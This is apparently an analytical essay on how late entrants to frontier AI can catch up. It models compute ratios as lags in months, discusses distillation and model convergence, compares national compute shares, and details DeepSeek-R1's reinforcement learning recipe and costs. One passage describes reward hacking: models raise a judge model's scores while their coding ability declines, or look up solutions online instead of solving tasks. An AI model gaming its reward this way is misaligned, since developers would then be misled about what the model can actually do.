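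MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence includes how long other countries took to copy the first American bomb, which they describe in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The Soviet Union had a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, some of Europe's best physicists and Stalin's full support. It still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several of its scientists had worked on it. Missing skill explains only part of the Soviet Union's four years because, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the country also needed a huge effort to produce the nuclear material while its economy was in ruins after the war.

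Know-how gives a country a lasting advantage only if the country keeps using it, and the United States has since had trouble reproducing some of its own technology. Gilli and Gilli describe its attempts to remake a material for its nuclear warheads that it had last produced in the 1980s. There were few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The effort took ten years and more than $90 million to succeed. In 2017, six years after the last F-22 had been built, an Air Force study put the cost of restarting production at about $10 billion, although some of that would presumably have gone on tools and suppliers rather than on recovering lost skill.

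R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied gas centrifuges, which many countries use to enrich uranium. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014), he concludes from the history of twenty countries that nearly all states could now develop the basic 1960s design without foreign help. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in the commentary *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty had no outside help.

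Kemp told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that technology had once been a real barrier, but that the barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s as once state-of-the-art manufacturing methods became ordinary. Running a research programme at all remained hard. Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed because of their own politics and bureaucracy. Jenkins notes that export controls still had some effect, because they forced countries to solve problems on their own and made the better machines harder to build.

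The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different outcomes. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the time a copy took with the time the original took, and find little saving. Kemp examines whether countries eventually succeed, and finds that most of those that tried did. Thirteen countries could have recreated the tacit knowledge without outside help. Having to recreate it can therefore delay a determined state for years without stopping it.

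The countries Kemp studied also had a fixed target. A 1960s machine gets easier to build every decade because the rest of industry improves. China was trying to match an aircraft that the United States could keep improving, and the sensors that aircraft had to face were improving too. A late entrant in AI faces both situations. Matching the best model of 2023 should become steadily easier, but matching the best current model may not. Which target matters depends on what the country wants the model for.

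### What lets know-how travel

These histories suggest most clearly that know-how is easier to copy when a technology has few interacting parts, since engineers have to discover most incompatibilities for themselves. Quick, cheap tests also help because they let a newcomer replace missing instruction with trial and error. The TEA laser was cheap enough for a university to try again after a failure, while a fighter engine that explodes on the test stand can set the work back by months.

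People who move between organisations bring know-how that documents leave out, as they did between the laser laboratories, but each person brings less of it when the skill is spread across thousands of people. A visible finished product shows a follower that the goal is possible and gives it a benchmark. The product does not necessarily reveal how it was made, and China still struggled with stealth technology even though it had the wreck of an F-117.

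The centrifuge and battleship projects could also rely on ordinary tools. Kemp's countries could use common workshop equipment for centrifuges, and Germany could use its existing steel industry for battleships. But the Soviet Union could not make American propellers without better milling machines.

The table scores frontier model training and advanced chip manufacturing on these features. The scores are judgements, because nobody has measured the two activities on a common scale.

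| Feature | Training a frontier model | Making advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Few interacting parts | Partly. The basic network design is simple and public, but data, training settings and hardware affect one another. | No. Hundreds of delicate steps have to work together. |
| Quick and cheap tests | Partly. Small experiments are quick, but a full-sized run can take months. | No. A trial batch needs a working factory and passes through it slowly. |
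| Mobile staff | Yes, though less so across borders. | Partly. People move, but each knows a small part of the process. |
| Visible finished product | Yes. Anyone with access can question the model, and some developers publish the weights. | Partly. Anyone can buy a chip and take it apart, but the chip does not reveal most of the process. |
| Ordinary tools | Partly. The software is widely available, but the best chips are scarce. | No. A few companies make the essential machines. |

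The scores in the chip-making column are fairly reliable. The staff score is debatable, since experienced engineers change employers and a well-chosen group may together know more than the table allows. But even with a more generous staff score, chips would still be much closer to fighter engines than to lasers, because the number of steps, the cost of each trial and the need for specialised machines all make it hard for a newcomer to catch up.

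Model training is harder to classify, and its score for tests is the most doubtful. Newcomers can easily repeat a small experiment on a few chips, which should help them as cheap parts helped the laser builders. But the leaders run a great many experiments, and some of what they learn appears only at full size. A developer with little compute can learn the general method from small experiments and still not know which settings fail in a large run. If large-scale failures turn out to be rare or easy to diagnose, the score of "partly" is too pessimistic.

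The score for staff is also likely to change. It is based on researchers moving between companies as they do now, but Leicht expects companies to keep their teams more isolated from one another. If training a model came to depend on thousands of specialists who each knew one part, hiring a few of them would help a rival much less. AI agents could make know-how easier or harder to copy. An agent that writes down every experiment turns some tacit knowledge into documents that a rival can steal, but a company that relies on its own agents has fewer employees for a rival to hire.

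Models differ from weapons most in how easily outsiders can examine them. Nobody outside the US Air Force can test an F-22, but a paying customer can send a model thousands of questions and train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Even without distillation, a rival learns that a method works and what the result should look like, as happened with OpenAI's o1. The leaders can limit what rivals learn by restricting access or keeping their strongest models for internal use, but they would then lose some of the revenue that pays for their next chips.

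## How a shortage of compute turns into a delay

A developer short of chips has to train smaller models and serve fewer customers. It also learns more slowly, because learning by trial and error uses compute.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much three companies spend on this kind of learning. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only 9.6 percent of it on the final runs that produced released models. MiniMax and Zhipu AI disclosed comparable figures when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million over a year, 22.6 percent of it on final runs, and Zhipu had spent $216 million, 12.3 percent of it on final runs. The rest paid for trial runs at various sizes, artificial training data and models the companies never released.

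If a follower could learn from the leaders which ideas work, it could skip many experiments and put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, as this would predict, but its video models account for much of the difference. Without those models' final runs, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, though that figure is too low because Denain and Wu could not also remove the experiments behind the video models. Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, but so far there is little sign that copying lets a follower skip most of the experiments.

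### Innovations that pay off only at scale

Many of these experiments aim to raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling efficiency gives a developer the same result as doubling its chips.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small developers gained as much as large ones, as that single figure suggests, by retraining small models with individual improvements removed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and all of them together, including the switch to the transformer, raised efficiency only about eightfold.

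Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers at several sizes alongside LSTMs, the network design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. They extrapolate that the factor would be about 350 at the compute budgets of 2023. The other large gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training data, which also matters more in large runs. These two changes make up 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. A developer with a very small budget may have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of better algorithms, which is less than it gained from better hardware.

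Applying these results to frontier models requires a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and the results only cover methods up to 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests another possible explanation for the pattern, which is that developers found methods that suit large runs because they were scaling up at the time. A developer with a fixed budget might find methods that suit small runs.

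Discovering a method can take far less compute than benefiting from it. Google's researchers trained all the models in their transformer paper on one machine with eight GPUs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. (This is a different Barnett from the co-author of the "dependency tree" essay.) About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips, or under a cap on total operations equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow a rival country's algorithmic progress.

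That conclusion seems too strong. Published papers leave out most failed attempts, and many leave out later full-scale tests. The catalogue also misses whatever the leading companies keep private. The compute behind a typical innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the median innovation would need hardware equal to roughly 1,000 H100s by 2028. Still, Barnett's evidence suggests that a country with few chips can produce good ideas. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations catalogued for its V3 model, although developers tend to cite their own work. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the companies with the most compute will often gain the most from such ideas, whoever has them first.

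### Developers with a tenth of the compute

The argument in Epoch AI's essay on developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute depends on this kind of asymmetry. An improvement that helps both sides equally leaves the gap unchanged, so to catch up, a follower needs something that helps it much more than it helps the leaders.

A company that is short of compute might make up for it by innovating faster, but Epoch AI thinks the companies with more compute probably innovate faster, if anything. They can run more experiments and pay researchers more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI also notes that transformer-based large language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. Still, a company with less compute has a strong reason to look for savings, and it loses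 less when a risky idea fails. DeepSeek has come up with several respected methods under these conditions.

Followers can copy a leader's work quickly. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design built a rival within seven months. The rival scored about 80 percent on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90 percent for the original, and may have used half the compute. But leaders also copy followers, most easily those that publish their models, and researchers move in both directions. A small company that made a real breakthrough would need more chips to exploit it fully. A large data centre takes about two years to build, and the leaders would probably have adopted the idea by then.

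Epoch AI guesses that distillation could make a tenfold gap several times smaller without closing it. It acknowledges that the evidence is limited and does not rule out a breakthrough that would change this assessment.

### From a ratio to a number of months

A simple formula converts a shortage of compute into a delay. Let R be the leader's effective compute divided by the follower's, and let G be the factor by which effective compute at the frontier grows each year. Suppose the follower has today what the leader had L years ago. Since then the leader's effective compute has grown by a factor of G multiplied by itself L times, or G^L, and this must equal R. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives the lag:

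L = ln R / ln G

If R is 10 and G is 12, the lag is 2.30 / 2.48 = 0.93 years, about 11 months. If distillation reduced R to 3.3, the lag would be about 6 months. Cutting R by two-thirds shortens the lag by only about half because the lag depends on the logarithm of R.

The value of 12 for G is roughly the product of two older estimates, that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year and that algorithmic efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year. Newer figures for compute are similar. OpenAI's computing power also grew about 4.1-fold a year, or 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The world's total AI computing capacity has grown more slowly, at about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

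Estimates of algorithmic progress vary more. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives 2.1-fold a year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that the progress shared by all developers between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or roughly 3.4-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | G | Lag if R = 10 | Lag if R = 3.3 |
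|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 (OpenAI) | 3.4 | 14 | 10 months | 5 months |
| 4.1 (OpenAI) | 2.8 | 11.5 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 4.1 (OpenAI) | 2.1 | 8.6 | 13 months | 7 months |
| 3.3 (world total) | 2.1 | 6.9 | 14 months | 7 months |

The lag is longer when growth is slower, because the leader needed more time to build up the same tenfold advantage. Growth may well slow. Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs has increased 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach its economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If nothing replaced that source of growth, a tenfold shortage would cause a delay of about 13 months instead of 11.

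As long as R and G stay the same, so does the lag. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute would be 11 months behind in both 2027 and 2035, even though the leader would be adding far more chips every year. Epoch AI guesses that the ratio has changed little so far, which would explain why open and Chinese models have stayed a roughly constant distance behind. If the leader's compute grew fourfold a year and the follower's only threefold, the lag would increase by about 1.4 months every year.

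All of this depends on strong assumptions, including that equal effective compute produces equal capability, whatever the developer's data and skill. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Meta's AI laboratory was using computing power equal to about 1.0 million H100 chips and Anthropic was using about 1.2 million. Anthropic is one of the three leaders and Meta is not, so something besides compute must separate them.

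The calculation also assumes that the follower gets new methods at the same time as the leader. If secrecy also kept the follower six months behind in algorithms, the ratio would rise from 10 to about 17, and the lag would grow by less than three months, from 11 months to about 14.

The formula also treats a gain in efficiency as equally useful at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. In the extreme case, better algorithms would not help a developer that could not also scale up. A follower would then have to match the leader's past compute in full, and a tenfold shortage would delay it by about 20 months. Finally, the formula assumes that the follower's data centres are already running. A country that starts from nothing has to add the time needed to build them.

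The formula can also be used to estimate the compute ratio from the delay. If G is 12, the three-month gap that Raschka found between Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best proprietary model implies a ratio of only about 1.9. Perhaps Moonshot has more compute than Zhipu or MiniMax, or copying and distillation work better than Epoch AI expects. Test scores may also overstate how close the followers are to the leaders.

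### Wider access and new capabilities

Followers catch up with old capabilities while leaders reach new ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute both to rising compute efficiency. Better hardware gives a developer more operations per dollar, and better algorithms give it more performance per operation. The cost of training a model to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

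Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this trend. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the developers with the largest budgets tend to reach new capabilities first.

If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold, the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold each year. A model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $255 million in a year and $65 million in two. A company that always spends $100 million could train it after about 20 months, but by then a company that always spends $1 billion could train a model that would cost $10 billion today.

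In this basic version, budgets stay constant, everybody gets the same efficiency gains, and developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax each of these assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others and published less about their methods, and both widen the gap. But API access and open weights let people use models they could never have trained.

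They also expect the leaders' advantage to shrink on tasks where performance reaches a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader is worth almost nothing. But in a direct contest, such as high-speed trading, a tiny advantage can bring most of the reward.

### Will small models converge on large ones?

Diminishing returns could in principle produce such a ceiling everywhere. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained on a small, fixed budget will approach the best models in performance, even if the leaders' budgets keep growing exponentially. They measure performance by loss, a model's average error in predicting text. Loss falls as effective compute, C, rises:

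loss = A × C^(−α) + L₀

L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, A is a constant, and α is about 0.155. Because α is small, halving the removable part of the loss takes nearly 90 times as much effective compute.

They assume that better hardware and algorithms make a fixed budget go 3.9 times as far each year. The leader gets the same benefit and also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold. If the two start level with a removable loss of 1, their losses develop as follows:

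| Years since they were level | Follower's removable loss | Leader's removable loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |

The difference in loss peaks after a little more than three years and then shrinks towards zero. With the same numbers, the lag formula gives a delay that keeps growing. The follower is 4.8 years behind after ten years and 9.6 years behind after twenty. Small models can therefore converge on large ones in loss while falling further behind in time, which leaves the question of whether the small remaining difference in loss has any practical value.

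Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge that their argument fits models that imitate a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model skills that the text does not contain. In their data on released models, those that were cheap to run had been closing in on the best ones. A comparison by model size was inconclusive, and the gap looked constant or even wider.

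*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, narrows the claim. It proves that small models must eventually converge with large ones on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On a measure without a limit, convergence normally requires performance to grow extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Otherwise, the leader keeps or extends its advantage.

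Their example of a measure with no upper limit is the length of task a model can complete. Suppose a model must get every step of a task right. If it fails on 1 percent of steps, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. If it fails on 0.1 percent, that length rises to about 693 steps. The two models would seem almost equal on a test of single steps, scoring 99 and 99.9 percent, even though the second can complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

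The right measure depends on the use. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger program doesn't help someone who wants only to beat human players, though it still helps someone who wants to beat other programs. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls on chips merely delay a rival's progress towards capabilities that have a natural limit, but can preserve a lasting gap in capabilities that don't. They add that even where convergence is certain, it may take a long time, and the gap may widen first.

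The best evidence on released models comes from Mertens and colleagues, who analysed the scores of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many academic subjects. At the frontier, training compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. Below the frontier, better methods mattered much more, and the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold. Within a single company, even after allowing for release dates, the more efficient models could get about 40 times as much out of their compute as the less efficient ones.

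These results match the access and performance effects well and give little support to the idea that small budgets would soon be enough at the frontier. The data cover only two and a half years, so they do not rule out convergence in the long run. They also come from one test and end before reinforcement learning took up a large share of training, so the balance between compute and methods may have changed since.

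### Compute by country

The United States is still pulling ahead in compute. It has acquired 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78 percent of the new supply in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in the Taiwanese news article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of their computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. Other countries are far behind. Epoch AI found in May 2025 that Germany, Japan and France, which used to be strong in scientific supercomputing, had only a marginal share of the world's AI clusters.

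Chinese officials and researchers often use a broader measure, a country's share of all computing capacity. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China's share at 21 percent and the American share at 46 percent (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). Such figures are less useful here, since ordinary servers contribute little to training a frontier model. The gap is much wider among the largest AI data centres. Only three of the 60 largest that were running or under construction in July 2026 were in China (Liang, 2026).

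With 72 percent of computing power against China's 10, R is about 7, and at a G of 12 China would be nine or ten months behind. But no country puts all its chips into one model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million, about a third of the world total. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies, which rent it to all kinds of customers.

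A country could partly make up for having fewer chips by concentrating them. A tenth of the world total is 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about as much as OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. If China gave half of that to a single developer, that developer would have about half of OpenAI's compute and, according to the formula, would be only three or four months behind.

The same arithmetic implies a surprisingly short lag for middle powers. A country with 1 percent of the world's AI compute could give one developer a tenth of what OpenAI had, which corresponds to a lag of about 11 months. However, the developer would need to be as skilled as OpenAI, and the country would have no chips left to run the finished model for its own people.

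## What a late entrant must learn to do reinforcement learning

The lag formula assumes that a follower has the leader's skill. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, much of that skill has concerned reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI kept its training method private. Four months after o1, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several tests, and described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports the settings, the cost and some of the failures, so it shows in unusual detail what a newcomer has to get right.

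### The base model

RL needs some successes to reinforce, so a developer has to start with a good enough pretrained model, or base model. Guo and colleagues first tried RL on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but as their answers got longer, the models repeated themselves instead of reasoning better. The same method worked on models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. A newcomer with only enough chips for the small models might have concluded that the method didn't work.

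Size is only part of the explanation, though. DeepSeek also got RL to work on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. After RL, it solved 22.3 percent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a hard high-school competition, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own finished version. Developers have to find out by trial which base models will respond.

A late entrant can use an existing base model instead of training its own. DeepSeek spent 2.788 million GPU-hours training V3, the model underneath R1, according to its own report, as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). Anyone can now download V3 or a newer open-weight model for free, but a late entrant still needs the chips to run it millions of times.

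### Tasks and graders

To train R1 to reason, DeepSeek collected 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-competition problems, 8,000 real software bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. Simple programs graded the model's work by comparing its answer with the known one or by running its code against tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to check.

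Even simple graders took some ingenuity to build. Programming-competition websites keep their test cases private, so DeepSeek had an older model write candidate tests for about 7,700 problems. DeepSeek then kept only the tests that correct solutions passed and that caught wrong solutions. A newcomer can copy this procedure from the paper.

Agents, which carry out a task over many steps, need more elaborate training environments. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this business for Epoch AI, describe environments that imitate Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal. In the Excel imitation, a model might have to build a table of revenue by region, which the grader then compares with a reference solution. Start-ups sell such environments. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000, and a single task usually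 costs $200 to $2,000.

A late entrant can often buy reinforcement learning tasks from the same sellers as the leaders. It may pay less than a leader that wants exclusive use of its tasks, because exclusive deals cost four to five times as much. But buyers have to judge quality for themselves. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many of the imitation websites for sale had too many bugs to be useful. Sellers can find experts to write tasks, but have trouble supervising them and checking their work as the business grows.

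### Generating attempts and updating the model

Once the tasks are ready, many copies of the model attempt them, and the cycle repeats after each adjustment of the weights. Most of the computing goes into generating attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. Epoch AI assumes that RL runs at 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. DeepSeek's engineers reduced the waste by speeding up the longest answers, which delay the others, and by grading some attempts while the model generated others. They published an outline of the system, but a newcomer would have to build and debug its own.

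DeepSeek's rule for adjusting the weights is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1. The older standard method, PPO, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. GRPO does without the second model by comparing several attempts at the same question with one another. Each attempt receives a reward r, and its advantage A is

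A = (r − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model attempts a question four times and only the first attempt is correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
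| 4 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The training software then makes the first attempt more likely and the other three less likely. If two of the four had been correct, the advantages would have been +1 for the correct attempts and −1 for the wrong ones, so a success counts for more when it is rare. If all four had been correct, or all four wrong, the model would have learned nothing from the question because no attempt would have scored better than the others.

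Two safeguards keep the adjustment from going too far. The first uses ρ, the adjusted model's probability of producing an attempt divided by the probability before the adjustment. A correct attempt contributes ρ × A to the total that the software maximises, but this contribution stops growing once ρ reaches 1 + ε. DeepSeek set ε to 10 for R1, so the first attempt in the example could contribute at most 11 × 1.73, or about 19. The second safeguard is a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

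DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental model that came before R1, on 32 questions per step, with 16 attempts at each question. Over 10,400 steps, that came to about 5.3 million attempts. GRPO often needs far more attempts per question than other methods, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Hard tasks take especially large amounts of compute because the model needs more attempts to succeed. If a model succeeds 2 percent of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 28 percent chance of containing a success, while a group of 128 has a 92 percent chance. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks that the model already solved 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries. Another suggestion was to drop a task once the success rate reached around 70 percent. A developer can copy the formula,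 but it has to keep finding new tasks of the right difficulty as its model improves.

### Stability and cheating

Small changes in settings can decide whether a training run works. Most public software sets PPO's λ to 0.95 by default. When Guo and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO on mathematics problems, PPO did much worse at that value but almost as well when λ was 1.0. A team that trusted the default could have rejected PPO by mistake. The limit on ρ also needs care, because a low limit discards useful information and a high one can make training unstable.

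DeepSeek also described two approaches it had given up: grading every step of an answer instead of only the result, and using a tree search like the one in AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Such reports save late entrants time, although a setting that suits one model may not suit another.

Developers also have to stop the model from earning high scores without doing the task, a problem known as reward hacking. When DeepSeek used a second model to judge how helpful answers were, the judge's scores went up while performance on programming problems went down. DeepSeek therefore used such judges only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final RL stage. In software tasks, a model may look up the solution online or find it in a later version of the code. One seller told Barber and Denain that checking for this takes "many many iterations". A late entrant can buy a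 grader, but its own model may find loopholes that the seller missed, so it has to do some of this checking itself.

### From o1 to R1 and its imitators

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by running RL directly on V3's base model. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, training it to imitate them. After a round of RL, DeepSeek used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 better examples, fine-tuned the base model on those, and ran RL again.

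DeepSeek's R1 had caught up with the December 2024 version of o1 in the kind of reasoning that RL teaches well, but not in general knowledge. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, compared with 79.2 percent for o1. It was slightly behind on competitive programming and further behind on graduate-level science, where it scored 71.5 percent and o1 scored 75.7 percent. The gap was widest on short factual questions, where R1 scored 30.1 percent and o1 scored 47.0 percent.

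The RL itself was cheap. The table uses DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per hour for each Nvidia H800 chip:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training V3 | 2,788,000 | $5.6 million |
| RL for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

Training after V3 cost $294,000, about 5 percent of the total. That figure excludes salaries and the preparatory experiments DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older chips, so a team without DeepSeek's experience would probably pay more.

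Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and makes a speculative guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. For the o1 figure, Epoch assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used relatively little compute afterwards. The tenfold difference therefore comes mostly from the two base models, and it does not show that DeepSeek's RL was ten times as efficient as OpenAI's.

Some of R1's ability may have come indirectly from OpenAI. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, although they say DeepSeek did not add them on purpose. They ran the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B partly to test whether RL works without such material. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, before o1 existed, so it could not have learned from o1's reasoning, and RL still improved it substantially. The method therefore probably works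 without reasoning taken from OpenAI's models, but results from a 7-billion-parameter model that solves 22 percent of the problems are weak evidence of how much of R1's own ability came from OpenAI.

University groups and others soon repeated parts of the work. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares how much computing they used. DeepScaleR took 3,800 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or about $4,500, STILL-3 took an estimated 1,200 hours on the same type, and Open-RS3 took 96 hours on a weaker chip. These three projects started from DeepSeek's models, which already had the benefit of R1's reasoning. SimpleRL-Zoo and Open-Reasoner-Zero come closer to independent replications, and the latter used PPO. This work made the basic method common knowledge, though it did not put the groups at the frontier.

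The four months between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are a fair measure only of how fast an experienced company could follow. When o1 came out, DeepSeek had already invented GRPO and was training V3, so it had what Cohen and Levinthal called the "absorptive capacity" to understand what OpenAI had done.

### Longer tasks in 2026

R1's success came on problems that a program can check quickly. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate that it slowed training. R1 solved 49.2 percent of the problems in a standard software test, not far above V3's 42.0 percent. By 2026 the leading companies were training agents on much longer tasks, so the o1 episode may be a poor guide to how quickly a follower can copy them.

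Moonshot moved into this kind of training in stages. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes producing artificial agent tasks at large scale and running RL in both real and simulated environments. Seven months later, *Kimi K2.5* (2026) added RL on text and images together, and a system in which several agents work on parts of a problem in parallel. For K3, released in July 2026, Moonshot ran its agents in 51 million sandboxes, which are virtual computers where a model can act without affecting anything outside. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, savings elsewhere in the design freed the compute for this.

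Moonshot released the sandbox platform and five other engineering projects under permissive licences, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on the model. A late entrant can now start with software that Moonshot had to build, but it would still need chips to run the platform and tasks to put inside it.

DeepSeek's recent reports suggest that the basic method has changed little. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company fine-tunes separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, improves each with GRPO, and then trains a single model to imitate them all. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses the same approach and states that its training after pretraining involves "no algorithmic innovation". The improvements came from automatic pipelines that produce more data, tasks and environments. DeepSeek reports that the model matches closed frontier models on standard agent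 tests but trails larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

The companies reported these results themselves, and the results are better evidence of performance on standard tests than on unusual work. Still, if a formula from February 2024 was good enough for DeepSeek's flagship in June 2026, a late entrant needs a supply of good tasks and the compute to use them, but does not need to keep discovering new algorithms.

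The leaders are spending heavily on tasks, but how much is unclear. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the next year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, put Anthropic's spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and projected three- to fivefold growth into 2026, still well short of $1 billion. If each task costs $200 to $2,000, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, whereas DeepSeek used fewer than 90,000 to train R1 in reasoning.

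Training a model on a task can cost as much as buying the task. Mechanize, which sells environments, assumes in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that a model attempts each task 64 times and uses 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per attempt, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. Mechanize takes the figure of 64 attempts from R1, but Guo and colleagues' paper on R1 gives 16, which would reduce the costs to $120 and $600. With either figure, a developer short of chips can make less use of the tasks it buys.

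Reinforcement learning (RL) is becoming somewhat more predictable. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Dhillon, Brandfonbrener and Agarwal (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test different recipes, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1. Performance followed an S-shaped curve as RL compute increased, with gains eventually leveling off. They could predict the later part of a run from the earlier part, and for their best recipe the predictions held up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Late entrants can use the published recipe and stop unpromising runs early.

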